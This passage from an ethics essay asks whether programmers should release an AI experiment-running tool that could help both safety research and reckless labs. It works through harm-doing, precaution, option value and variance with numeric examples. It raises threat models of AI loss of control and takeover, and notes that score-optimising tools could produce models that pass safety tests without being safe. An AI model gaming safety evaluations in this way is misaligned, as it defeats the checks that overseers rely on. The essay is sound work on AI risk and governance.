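The programmers can also say that they won't build the dangerous AI themselves. The philosopher Warren Quinn thought that the usual rule against doing harm might not cover distant harms for which somebody closer to the victim is more directly to blame. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree. They imagine an arms dealer who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that he will use them to murder civilians. He will buy from a competitor if she refuses. They think she should refuse anyway, which suggests that a seller can take part in a harm even if the buyer carries it out. (Whether it matters that the competitor would sell is a separate question.)

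Yet nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for a murder, as Trusilo and Danks note in discussing developers' responsibility for distant uses of their products. Unlike the dealer, who knows her customer and what he will do, the manufacturer knows only that a few of its customers will be violent, and most of those could easily find another weapon. The experiment runner falls between the two. Most of its users will have respectable aims, but it could greatly speed up a careless laboratory's work, and the team can't choose its users once the code is public.

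It also matters whether the toolmaker makes the harm more likely or merely changes how it happens. In the forum essay *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a driver cuts off Eric, who is on his way to rob a bank. Eric arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes a little differently. The driver has affected the robbery without wronging its victims. A commenter on the essay compares this with blaming carbon emissions for a flood. Almost any change in history would have altered which floods occurred, but emissions made floods of that kind more likely. The team is in the driver's position only if its tool changes which laboratory loses control of an AI, or on which day, without making such an event more likely.

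How much responsibility passes from the builders to a tool's user also depends on what the user knows and wants. A criminal who uses the experiment runner to build a hacking system knows he is doing wrong and could have stopped, so most of the blame is his. The team is still partly to blame if it could have foreseen such misuse, and more so if he explained his plans before the team helped him install the software.

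A laboratory might use the tool to build a stronger model and then lose control of it by accident, without wanting to harm anybody. If the laboratory was reckless, it deserves much of the blame. But if it took every known precaution, it has done nothing worse than the team that built the tool. Both risked other people's lives in the hope of doing good, and there is no wrongdoer to take the blame instead. So the team may bear a larger share of the responsibility for an accident than for misuse, even though misuse is easier to picture.

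The AI itself is probably not the missing wrongdoer. In Kamm's example, the ambulance's AI decides when to run someone over, and MacAskill and Mogensen still think the rule against doing harm binds the community. An unaligned AI, unlike the ambulance, does something its makers never wanted, but they could foresee that it might.

Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had engineered a strain of mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, that killed even vaccinated mice. The work might have helped control plagues of mice, but it might also have helped someone make a human virus that defeats vaccines. *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2008) argues that scientists should know how others could misuse their work and should sometimes avoid a project if the potential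 for misuse is great. The philosopher Thomas Douglas has examined an approach based on expected value, but it would require the calculation that our team couldn't complete.

The biological debate is mostly about people who want to cause harm. A scientist can respond by withholding a method or sharing it only with colleagues she has reason to trust. Such screening would help our team guard against criminals, but it would do much less to prevent an accident at a respectable laboratory, because the laboratory would pass the checks.

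Another possible defence appeals to the builders' intentions. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even if it would be wrong to cause that harm on purpose or as a means to something else. A bomber pilot who destroys a weapons factory may foresee that some people living nearby will die, but their deaths don't help him destroy it. Our programmers don't want a catastrophe, and one wouldn't help them make AI safe. Even if they try to get every laboratory to use the tool, because a popular tool is easier to maintain, they still aren't aiming at a catastrophe.

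Under the doctrine of double effect, good intentions excuse a harmful side effect only if the good is important enough to justify the harm. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology* (2021) points out that even an unintended harm can make an act wrong if it outweighs the expected benefits. The doctrine clears the programmers of using other people's deaths as a means, but hardly anyone had accused them of that. They still need to weigh the harm against the benefits, and they don't know how.

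### The paralysis argument

A defender of the team might reply that any rule strict enough to forbid the release would forbid almost everything else. MacAskill and Mogensen have an argument of this kind against anyone who thinks harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them. In brief, it goes as follows:

1. Almost anything we do changes which people are conceived, and therefore causes many harms and benefits that we can't foresee.
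2. We have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these effects.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm, and stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. The effects we can't foresee matter far more than those we can.
5. Therefore, we should do as little as possible.

The first premise relies on the same mechanism as Greaves's story of the old lady crossing the road. MacAskill and Mogensen add figures for driving to the supermarket. An American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in 1,000 accidents are fatal. If the trip leads to the birth of people who wouldn't otherwise have existed, roughly one in a hundred of those who become drivers will be in a fatal accident.

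Suppose the trip to buy milk eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100 others, while staying at home allows 100 deaths and 100 rescues. Suppose also that a death we cause counts three times as much as a death we allow or a life we save. The trip then scores 100 − 300, or −200, and staying at home scores 100 − 100, or zero. The benefit of having milk is unlikely to make up the difference.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that we should all sit still as absurd, and as a reason to doubt ordinary views about harm. Their preferred solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for instance by making human extinction less likely, because the good these acts aim at is then as large as their unforeseeable effects. This seems to suit a team that works on AI safety, but only if it has some reason to think its tool will improve the future. The forum essay argues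 that this solution fails for anyone who accepts the rest of the argument, because whatever makes a long human future more likely also makes a future full of suffering more likely, and a strong rule against doing harm would forbid taking that chance.

Many of the replies try to exclude unforeseeable effects from the rule against doing harm. Lenman thought that a conscientious person should normally ignore such effects. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a button that has a small chance of killing one person. If that chance is just low enough to ignore, the same chance of killing a million people is too high to ignore. Others say that the chain of causes is too long and complicated to count as doing harm. But someone who presses a button on a box of mysterious machinery, knowing that a particular person will die as a result, has killed that person however complicated the machinery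 is.

The forum essay objects that the argument would also forbid having children, since a child's life and descendants bring countless harms and benefits that the parents can't foresee. Few philosophers who believe in rules against harm accept that conclusion, though they have long debated the ethics of having children. The essay suggests that the good effects of a typical life may greatly outnumber the bad. That alone doesn't solve the problem as MacAskill and Mogensen pose it. If the trip prevents 500 deaths and causes 100, it scores 200, while staying at home allows 500 rescues and 100 deaths and scores 400.

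Unruh's reply is more promising. A rock lies on the rail of a motorway bridge and will soon fall onto the traffic. Ann swaps it for an identical rock, which will fall at some other moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has helped to cause that death, but she hasn't put any driver in more danger than before. Unruh thinks a trip to the supermarket is like the swap, because it is as likely to prevent any given future person's early death as to cause it. In the published version of her reply, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores the view that if an act raises nobody's risk, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

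Kamm's ambulance is a problem for this reply because it also seems to leave everyone safer. Unruh answers that a lower risk of one harm doesn't cancel a higher risk of another. A company may not expose its customers to a risk of one cancer just because its product protects them equally well against a different one. Similarly, the ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and, separately, more likely to survive if they need a hospital. It would be different if the community bought an ordinary extra ambulance, which would add to the risk of accidents, and trained its ambulance drivers well enough to bring that risk back down.

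Suppose the programmers knew that the odds were exactly even, so that everybody's chance of catastrophe stayed at 10%. If death in an AI catastrophe is a single kind of harm, releasing the tool is like swapping the rock. But releasing it looks more like the ambulance case if we consider that the tool would make it more likely both that a careless laboratory builds something dangerous and that other people know how to make AI safe.

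The programmers don't know that the odds are even. Unlike someone driving to the supermarket, they have specific reasons to think they might make everyone less safe, so the comparison with everyday life fails. We can therefore reject the paralysis argument and still object to the release.

Unruh describes someone who could tip an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poison there. She thinks the rule against doing harm applies even though nobody can say when the poison will appear or whom it will hurt. To make her example more like the team's, suppose the well already contains something that might kill the whole village, and the chemical will either remove some of it or add more. I suspect most people would want a stranger with the chemical to leave the well alone until he had some reason to think it would help, even if his intentions were good.

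If that reaction is right, it breaks the tie between releasing the tool and keeping it private. Suppose again that harm the team does counts three times as much as harm it prevents. Release is then justified only if the programmers' credence that the tool helps is at least 75%. At that credence, the chance of lowering the danger by two percentage points balances the 25% chance of raising it by two points, counted three times. Every credence in their range from 40% to 60% is below 75%, so maximality, which permitted the release when all harms counted equally, now forbids it.

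The factor of three is invented, and there are reasons to lower it. *The Paralysis of Deontology* suggests that our intuitions about doing harm depend mostly on how vivid the victim is. If so, a principled version of the rule may not weigh doing harm much more heavily than allowing it. The team may also bear less of the responsibility because laboratories stand between it and any victims. If the factor is only 1.2, the credence required falls to about 55%. Some reasonable credences then meet the threshold and others don't, so maximality permits the team to release the tool after all.

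## Does the chance of an irreversible catastrophe forbid building?

Human extinction would be irreversible, so many people think the programmers should not build the experiment runner if there is a real chance it would help to cause extinction, whatever good it might do. In environmental policy this attitude is called the *precautionary principle*, or "better safe than sorry".

### A weak form and a strong form

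The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a well-known weak form of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection. The principle responds to a history of ignored warnings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos until scientists had proved the link with disease, when it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

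Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody may pursue a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe. Barnett and Scher (2025) apply a similar standard to AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think people should not build systems that could lead to extinction without "justified confidence in a positive outcome". Reaching that confidence could take decades of research, and they want a worldwide halt in the meantime.

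Under the weak form, the team can't refuse safeguards just because nobody has proved that its tool does harm. But the weak form doesn't require the team to keep the tool private, and only the strong form could forbid release. A supporter could even use the weak form to argue for release, on the grounds that unaligned AI threatens irreversible damage, the tool is an inexpensive protection, and a lack of proof that it works is no reason to hold it back.

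### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a more limited principle. He starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is a relative of the worst-probability rule. Maximin gives absurd advice if people use it everywhere. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it recommends the first, even when the 15 is 99% likely. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, therefore restricts it with three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

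1. People have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little for gains above the minimum that they can secure by being cautious.
3. They face outcomes that are unacceptable.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the second condition confines the principle to trivial cases, and that the principle could not apply to climate change because cutting emissions costs so much. Gardiner replies that a large sum may still matter little. If getting our luxury goods two years later would guarantee that we avoid a climate catastrophe and that everyone has a decent life, we might not care much about the luxuries, however expensive they were.

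The team meets the first condition well enough, since its reasonable credences that the tool helps run from 40% to 60%.

It doesn't meet the second. Keeping the tool private still leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. The team would also give up a possible cut of two percentage points in the chance of extinction, or about 160 million lives saved in expectation, which most people would care about.

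The third condition holds, but it doesn't help the team choose. The worst outcome is extinction whether or not they release the tool, so maximin ranks the two acts equally. The team could compare the chances of extinction instead of the outcomes, and 12% is worse than 10%. But nobody would be content to secure a 10% chance of extinction as their minimum.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks the problem is general. He reads Gardiner as requiring that the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe and requires giving up very little. Many decision rules give the same answer in such easy cases, so we learn little from them about what to do when the conditions fail. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, denying that any single rule captures what careful people do.

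Gardiner's principle could still forbid the release if a global halt were working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would rely partly on limits on hardware. It would also have to cover AI that can do much of AI research, because such AI could make up for the missing chips by finding more efficient algorithms. Under such a halt, keeping the experiment runner private would preserve something close to safety, and the main downside would be slower progress. Today, keeping it private would provide less safety.

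### The charge that strong precaution forbids everything

Sunstein argues more broadly in *Precautions & nature* that regulation always creates risks of its own, so the strong principle rules out the steps it requires. It threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

Suppose the team adopts a rule that nobody may do anything that might make a catastrophe more likely until they have shown that it won't. Releasing the tool might raise the chance from 10% to 12%. Keeping it private might leave the chance at 10% when releasing it could have lowered it to 8%. Studying it for a year might keep it from safety researchers when they need it most, and giving it only to trusted colleagues might do either kind of harm on a smaller scale. The team can't show that any of these options is safe, so it can't obey the rule.

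Steel points out that requiring a minimum standard of evidence doesn't fix the rule, because the dangers of the precaution may meet the same standard. If a 40% credence that releasing the tool does harm is enough to forbid releasing it, a 40% credence that withholding it does harm is enough to forbid withholding it. Steel also sees no justification for considering only the danger people have in mind and leaving out another serious and plausible harm. A surgeon does this when she prescribes antibiotics against infection and ignores the resistant bacteria they may breed.

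Defenders of precaution often reply that the dangers on the two sides are rarely so even. Steel studied supposed cases of excessive caution and found that governments had often not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Slow responses to early warnings had frequently led to lasting harm. He blames a bias towards delay when an influential party gains soon and the harm is uncertain or far away. AI developers are in that position, and the programmers are too, to a small degree, so they should be suspicious of their own optimism. But in most of Steel's cases a government could reduce a danger by restricting its source, whereas our team would not reduce the 10% by holding back.

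In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson made a formal version of the charge, arguing that any serious precautionary rule for choosing between acts conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of his premises. Others object that Peterson assumes people can list every outcome and compare their likelihoods, when precaution is meant for cases where they can't. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) extends Peterson's line of argument to such cases.

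### Precautions that don't condemn themselves

Steel's own answer to Sunstein is a test of *consistency*. Each version of the precautionary principle links a kind of harm and a standard of evidence to a precaution, and it can justify that precaution only if it doesn't also count against taking it. The version "if there is a credible way for an act to make extinction more likely, don't do it" fails this test. It counts against releasing the tool, because careless laboratories could use it, but also against withholding it, because safety researchers would go without. It therefore can't justify withholding the tool.

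We could require stronger evidence before forbidding an act, for instance that the chance of harm is above 50% on every reasonable credence. While the reasonable credences run from 40% to 60%, this version forbids neither act, so it is consistent but doesn't help the programmers choose. It would forbid release only if they learned enough for maximality to forbid it too.

A smaller precaution may pass the test that withholding the whole tool fails. Suppose one component coordinates experiments across thousands of chips, and safety researchers almost never need it. The programmers have good evidence that including it could do harm and little evidence that leaving it out could do harm, so they can consistently apply Steel's principle to leave it out. Steel also requires *efficiency*, which means choosing the less burdensome of two precautions that pass. If limiting the number of chips would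 protect people as well as removing the component, the programmers should choose whichever burdens users less.

### Only the harms one would cause

Sunstein's charge also fails if the principle covers only harm that people would cause by their own actions. The programmers would then have to avoid raising the chance of catastrophe but would have no equally strict duty to lower it, so they could obey the principle by keeping the tool private.

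Steel rejects this reply for environmental policy because a government that passes a regulation is acting, and so causes whatever harm the regulation does. This objection doesn't apply to our programmers, because not publishing their own code is a very clear case of not acting. The reply therefore works better for a private builder than for the officials who usually invoke the principle.

The principle forbids too much. Suppose the programmers thought their tool had a 95% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe to 8% and a 5% chance of raising it to 12%. Releasing the tool would bring the average risk down to 8.2%, yet the principle would still forbid it. It would also forbid most research on AI safety, since nearly all of it could backfire. To avoid this, we have to let a large enough expected benefit outweigh the harm we might cause. We then need to know how much more the harm counts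 than the benefit, which is still unsettled because the factor of three was invented.

### Keeping choices open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different reason for caution. They showed that when people are uncertain about the outcomes, may learn more later, and can't undo one of the options, the reversible options have extra value because they preserve later choices. This is now known as *quasi-option value*. For example, leaving a rainforest standing preserves the choice to cut it down next year, while cutting it down is permanent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument can support precaution even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

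*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. This is true whether or not the tool contributed to the catastrophe, so by itself it gives the programmers no reason to prefer either act. But publishing the code is also irreversible once strangers have copied it, whereas the programmers can still publish code they have kept private.

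Suppose the odds are even, and a year of study would show for certain whether the tool helps. If the programmers release it now, the average chance of catastrophe is 10%. If they wait and release it only if the study shows that it helps, the chance is 8% in half the cases and 10% in the other half, for an average of 9%. Waiting lowers the average risk by one percentage point, even though releasing the tool and keeping it private permanently seemed equally risky. If the study is right only 60% of the time, the average is 9.8%, and if it is right only half the time, waiting does not reduce the risk.

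A real study would probably be closer to the coin, since the programmers may learn part of what they need to know only when people use the tool. But they could find out in a few months who wants it, and that might be worth waiting for.

This argument applies much more to publishing a tool than to building one. Programmers who keep a finished tool on their own machines can still choose whether to publish it, unless somebody steals it or they find, after a year's work, that they can't resist publishing it.

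### Whether delay can be undone

Waiting can close off options too. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that puts off cutting emissions can't simply catch up later. If our programmers wait until next year to publish, safety researchers can't recover the year they could have spent using the tool.

Suppose a year's delay reduces the tool's effect, good or bad, by a quarter, so that it would change the chance of catastrophe to 8.5% or 11.5%. If the programmers are 60% confident that the tool helps, the average chance of catastrophe is 9.6% if they release it now. Waiting for a perfectly reliable study lowers that to 9.1%. But if the study is right less than two times in three, releasing now is better.

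Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a much larger loss from delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and he considers only people who are already alive. If they have 40 years left on average, and would live for 1,400 more if superintelligence went well, then going ahead lengthens their lives on average even with a 97% chance that it kills them all, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than 40. In his fuller models, which allow for progress in safety, the best strategy for many inputs is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

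One critic answered that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself, in his post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk and that an overall verdict would have to consider more than he covers.

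Even if we count only people now alive, Bostrom's argument gives little support for building the experiment runner. About 60 million people die each year. If the tool brought superintelligence forward by three days, and superintelligence saved everyone who would have died in that time, about half a million people would be saved. The change of two percentage points in our example would save or lose 160 million lives in expectation, so the tool's effect on the danger matters far more than how much sooner superintelligence arrives.

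People who propose a long delay also have to say how it would end. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for putting off superintelligence until 2040. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers ending a treaty once scientists conclude that the risk is low enough, but warns that member countries might disagree with their own expert council. If nobody can agree on when to end a temporary halt, it may become permanent. A team that keeps its tool private "for now" faces the same danger unless it decides in advance what would lead it to release the tool.

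### Who has to show what

While the evidence is missing, it matters a great deal who has to supply it. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on the Wingspread Statement, a stronger version of the precautionary principle than the Rio Declaration's. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, takes the same view of artificial general intelligence, AI with a human's breadth of ability. He argues that the burden of proof is on its proponents to show that the risks are manageable. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for 450 million years without general intelligence, he notes, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. He concludes that nobody has established that general intelligence helps a species survive, and that even aligned AI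 might inherit the problem.

One species is weak evidence for this, and Klotz grants that there is force in the objection that a sufficiently intelligent species might prevent its own extinction. But his view of the burden of proof could still hold without the evolutionary argument, because it requires only that the possible harm be existential and the case for safety be weak.

Klotz denies that putting the burden on proponents amounts to a ban. It would amount to one for our team if the programmers had to prove a net benefit, because nobody can measure a tool's net effect. But most defenders of a reversed burden ask only for enough evidence to meet some threshold. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests dividing the burden, so that opponents offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and proponents provide certain information about the activity before they get approval. She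 also warns that presuming an activity safe until someone proves otherwise may lead its proponents to deliberately avoid finding out whether it is.

A critic of the experiment runner would then have to describe a specific way it could do harm and give some evidence for it. The programmers would have to say who is likely to use the tool, which features mainly help capabilities research, what narrower tools they considered, and what they could learn by waiting. They can find out most of this more easily than anyone else can. They should also show their answers to people outside the team, since the Wingspread Statement calls for an open process that includes those who may be affected. Until they have done this, they should keep the code private, because they can publish it later but can't take it back once it is public.

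## Does reducing variance justify building?

The team's defender has another argument, which doesn't require showing that the experiment runner does good on average. The defender says that better research tools make both the worst and the best futures less likely, which narrows the range of outcomes without changing the average. Most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, so, on this argument, they should welcome a tool that does something similar for the world.

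Reducing variance justifies building the tool only if the tool's average effect is zero, it narrows the range of ways the world could turn out, and a narrower range is better when the average stays the same. The team can't say that the first condition holds, because the average effect is unknown. They might improve their estimate of it by pooling several people's judgements or trying the tool on a few users first, but a better estimate doesn't by itself narrow the range of outcomes.

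### A catastrophe that happens or doesn't

If a catastrophe counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and a catastrophe has probability p, then the average outcome is p. The outcome is 1 − p away from the average with probability p, and p away with probability 1 − p, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When p is 10%, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a tool is equally likely to lower it to 8% or raise it to 12%. The overall chance is still 10%. If we count catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, the variance is still 0.09, because with only two possible outcomes the probability determines the variance. A tool that doesn't change the overall chance of catastrophe therefore can't reduce the variance.

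A defender might reply that the 10% is itself uncertain and the tool could reduce that uncertainty, but this wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely. Perhaps the danger without the tool is either 2% or 18%, with equal odds, and the tool changes these to 4% and 16%. The average is still 10%, and people will still either suffer a catastrophe or not.

A tool can lower variance by making catastrophe more likely. If a tool cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, the variance falls from 0.09 to 0.0736. If it instead raises the chance from 90% to 92%, the variance falls by the same amount, because catastrophe is now closer to certain. When there is one good outcome and one bad one, people should want the bad one to be less likely, whatever their attitude to risk, and the variance adds no information once they know the probability.

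### Outcomes that come in degrees

The argument has a better chance if futures can be more or less good. Let V be the value of the world without the tool and D the tool's effect, so that the world with the tool is worth V + D. Write v and d for the distance of each from its own average. The total is then v + d away from its average, and (v + d)² = v² + d² + 2vd. Averaging each term over all the possibilities gives:

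Var(V + D) = Var(V) + Var(D) + 2Cov(V, D)

The last term contains the *covariance*, the average of v times d, which measures whether the two tend to rise and fall together. Var(D) is positive for any tool whose effect is uncertain, so such a tool reduces the total variance only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it, which means below minus half of Var(D). The tool has to do good mostly where things would otherwise go badly, and harm mostly where they would otherwise go well.

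Suppose the world without the tool will be worth either 25 or 100, with equal odds, and the tool adds or subtracts 9. To represent someone who dislikes risk, we can score each outcome by its square root, so that an improvement from 16 to 25 counts as much as one from 81 to 100.

| Case | Bad world | Good world | Variance | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 100 | 1,406 | 7.50 |
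| Tool helps in the bad world, harms in the good one | 34 | 91 | 812 | 7.69 |
| Tool helps in the good world, harms in the bad one | 16 | 109 | 2,162 | 7.22 |
| Effect unrelated to the world | 16 or 34 | 91 or 109 | 1,487 | 7.45 |

In every row, the tool's average effect is zero and the average value of the world is 62.5. Yet a risk-averse person should welcome the tool in the second row and reject it in the other two. A team that knows nothing about where its tool would help can't assume that the second row applies. If it treats the tool's effect as unrelated to the state of the world, the last row applies, where a risk-averse person would find the tool slightly worse than no tool.

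Suppose the programmers know that either the second or the third row is right. The tool reduces the variance if they give the second row more than a 56% chance, but it raises the average square root above 7.50 only if they give that row slightly more than 60%. At 58%, the variance falls to about 1,379, but the average square root is still only 7.49, because there is now a 21% chance of ending up with 16, which is worse than any possible outcome without the tool. An unusually good outcome adds as much to the variance as a bad one equally far from the average, but people who dislike risk mostly mind the bad one. So even a proven fall in variance wouldn't show that a cautious person should want the tool.

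If the programmers' reasonable credences in the second row run from 40% to 60%, the tool scores below 7.50 on all of them, and maximality forbids someone with this attitude from releasing it. Release would be permissible if the range extended to 61%. But a team relying on this argument would have to know more than our team does.

If the team knew that the tool would help in the bad world and harm in the good one, the argument would be strong. Someone who scored outcomes by their square roots would accept the tool even if it also lowered the average outcome by 2.6 units, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. But the same person should refuse if the average loss were 3 units. So a team that doesn't know the average effect still needs some limit on how bad it could be before this argument can justify building.

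### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, reaches a similar condition by considering a donor with $200 to give and two charities to choose from. Each $100 does two units of good if the charity's approach works and one if it doesn't, and the two approaches are equally likely to work. If they always work or fail together, splitting the money changes nothing. The less their successes overlap, the more a risk-averse donor gains by splitting, and the gain is largest when one approach works only if the other fails.

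This assumes that the world without the donation holds no risk. Buchak points out that it usually does, in which case splitting the donation may be the wrong way to be cautious. Suppose one charity's vitamins protect people against a disease that may be present, while the other's improve the lives of healthy people. A cautious donor could sensibly give everything to the first, because it helps in the circumstances she fears most.

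She also compares three kinds of programme that raise expected value by the same amount. In her example the world might turn out terribly (−100), normally (0) or wonderfully (100). *Existential insurance* makes the terrible outcome one percentage point less likely, an *existential lottery ticket* makes the wonderful outcome one percentage point more likely, and a steady programme adds about one unit of value if things turn out normally. Someone who cares only about expected value is indifferent between them. A risk-averse person prefers the insurance, then the steady programme, then the lottery ticket.

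The variance argument therefore depends on which of these a research tool resembles. If Yudhister Kumar is right that proofs matter most when alignment is hard, a proof tool works somewhat like insurance, because it helps most when ordinary methods fail. The experiment runner may be closer to a lottery ticket. It works by improving a score, so it should help most if people already know how to test whether an AI is safe. If the tests are misleading, as Lermen fears, the tool will quickly produce models that pass them without being safe. It would then help when things were already going well and do harm when they were going badly, as in the third row of the table. Nobody has measured the covariance for either tool, but the available reasons count against the experiment runner.

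People may also dislike *ambiguity*, or not knowing the probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to the same bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black. In Buchak's comparison, ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme, because nobody knows precisely how much either existential programme changes the odds. A person who dislikes both risk and ambiguity may therefore be torn about insurance whose effect is unclear.

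Combining two tools can remove ambiguity that neither removes alone, but only if the probabilities that make one look bad make the other look good. This was true of the experiment runner and proof tool in the earlier example, where the average chance of catastrophe depended on the programmers' credence with either tool alone but not with both. A funder who pays for a set of tools chosen to offset one another can therefore make a better case for building than a team with a single tool, but the funder has to know which tools offset each other.

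There is also a limit to how much reducing variance matters for a small tool. Buchak cites a result from the philosopher Christian Tarsney about choices made when the value of everything the choice doesn't affect is very uncertain, with a substantial chance of extreme outcomes. Enough of this background uncertainty can give the option with the higher expected value at least as good a chance as the other option of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Even a risk-averse person should then choose it. The future of AI may be uncertain in this way. If it is, the decision depends on the tool's average effect, which the variance argument was supposed to let the team ignore.

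### A danger that lasts

The discussion so far has assumed that people face the danger only once. If they face it repeatedly, uncertainty about its size starts to matter, but its effect is the opposite of what the defender needs.

Suppose humanity has to get through ten periods, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. It survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. Suppose the team's tool is equally likely to change the chance of catastrophe to 8% in every period or to 12% in every period. The chance of survival is then 43.4% in the first case and 27.9% in the second, for an average of 35.6%. The tool raises the chance of survival by about 0.8 percentage points, even though its expected effect on the danger in each period is zero.

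The gain comes from the later periods. In the first period, the chance of catastrophe is 10% with or without the tool. But worlds where the tool did harm are less likely to survive each period, so the tool helped in a growing share of the worlds that remain. By the tenth period, the average chance of catastrophe in those remaining worlds is about 9.6%.

The result holds only if the tool's effect lasts and stays in the same direction. If a fresh coin toss in each period decided whether the tool helped or harmed, the risk in each period would be 10% and the chance of survival would return to 34.9%.

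In this case, the defender's narrowing tool reduces uncertainty about how dangerous the world is but makes catastrophe more likely over time. Without the tool, the danger in each period is either 2% or 18%, and the average chance of surviving ten periods is 47.7%. With it, the danger is either 4% or 16%, and the average chance of survival drops to 42.0%. In the more dangerous world, people would probably fail either way, so the tool raises their chance of survival only from 13.7% to 17.5%. In the safer world, it lowers their chance from 81.7% to 66.5%.

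A defender could drop the claim about narrowing and use this result instead. In the ten-period case with 8% or 12%, release breaks even at a credence of about 45% that the tool helps, instead of 50%. This strengthens the team's case but doesn't settle it, because the programmers' reasonable credences go as low as 40%. The result also assumes that the danger continues at a steady rate. If there is one critical transition to superintelligent AI, which people either survive or don't, no later periods exist to produce the gain.

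### When failure is the default

Some people who expect AI to go badly want more variance. Startup founders have a similar rule of thumb that a company should take long shots if it will run out of money on its present course, and avoid them if it is on its way to making a profit. After failing to get a loan, the founder of FedEx is said to have taken the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill and kept the company running for another week.

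The same logic applies whenever people need to clear a threshold. Suppose humanity survives superintelligent AI only if its preparedness score reaches 100, and the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the average is 70, the chance of survival is about 0.1%, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to 6.7%. If the average is 130, the same change lowers the chance of survival from 99.9% to 93.3%. A wider spread therefore improves the chance of survival only when the average is below the threshold.

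It therefore matters whether a tool has no average effect on the quality of preparation or no average effect on the chance of catastrophe. A tool of the first kind can still raise the chance of catastrophe when that chance is low and reduce it when it is high. Suppose the chance is 10%, which corresponds to an average score of about 113. Adding a tool whose effect on the score averages zero, has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to everything else raises the chance to about 11%. If the chance had started at 90%, the same tool would have reduced it to about 89%.

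Failure isn't the default in the team's example, so this reasoning counts against adding variance. Some people think the true figure is much worse than 10%. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how people might avoid an AI takeover with the help of luck, rejects the idea that humanity is stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve". This S-shaped curve relates the chance of success to how well people handle the problem. At the bottom it is almost flat, so small improvements achieve little and a long shot looks attractive. Around the middle, where the essay's view seems to put us, the curve is steep and nearly straight, so the average quality of the work matters a great deal and the spread hardly matters.

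Even a pessimist who builds a tool in the hope that more variance will improve the odds is relying on other people not to do the same. Suppose three laboratories each try a desperate plan that has a 10% chance of going well and otherwise ends in a loss of control that destroys everyone. People survive only if all three plans go well, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is one in a thousand. FedEx could gamble alone because a loss would not have bankrupted other companies.

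The case for a gamble also depends on what would happen without it. Every person now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously, which is why Bostrom could compare superintelligence to risky surgery. Humanity as a whole may survive for many thousands of years without superintelligence. The case for gambling is therefore much stronger for people now alive than for humanity as a whole, and a team that releases dangerous software would be gambling with both.

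### Never betting everything

The writer Scott Alexander has used a theory of gambling to argue that AI calls for more caution than other technologies. A gambler starts with $1,000 and, once a day, can bet any part of her money on a double-or-nothing coin toss. She is slightly psychic and guesses right 75% of the time, so each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average. If she bets everything every day, she will have about $7,600 on average after five days. But there is a 76% chance that she will have lost everything, and the average is high only because of the other 24% of cases.

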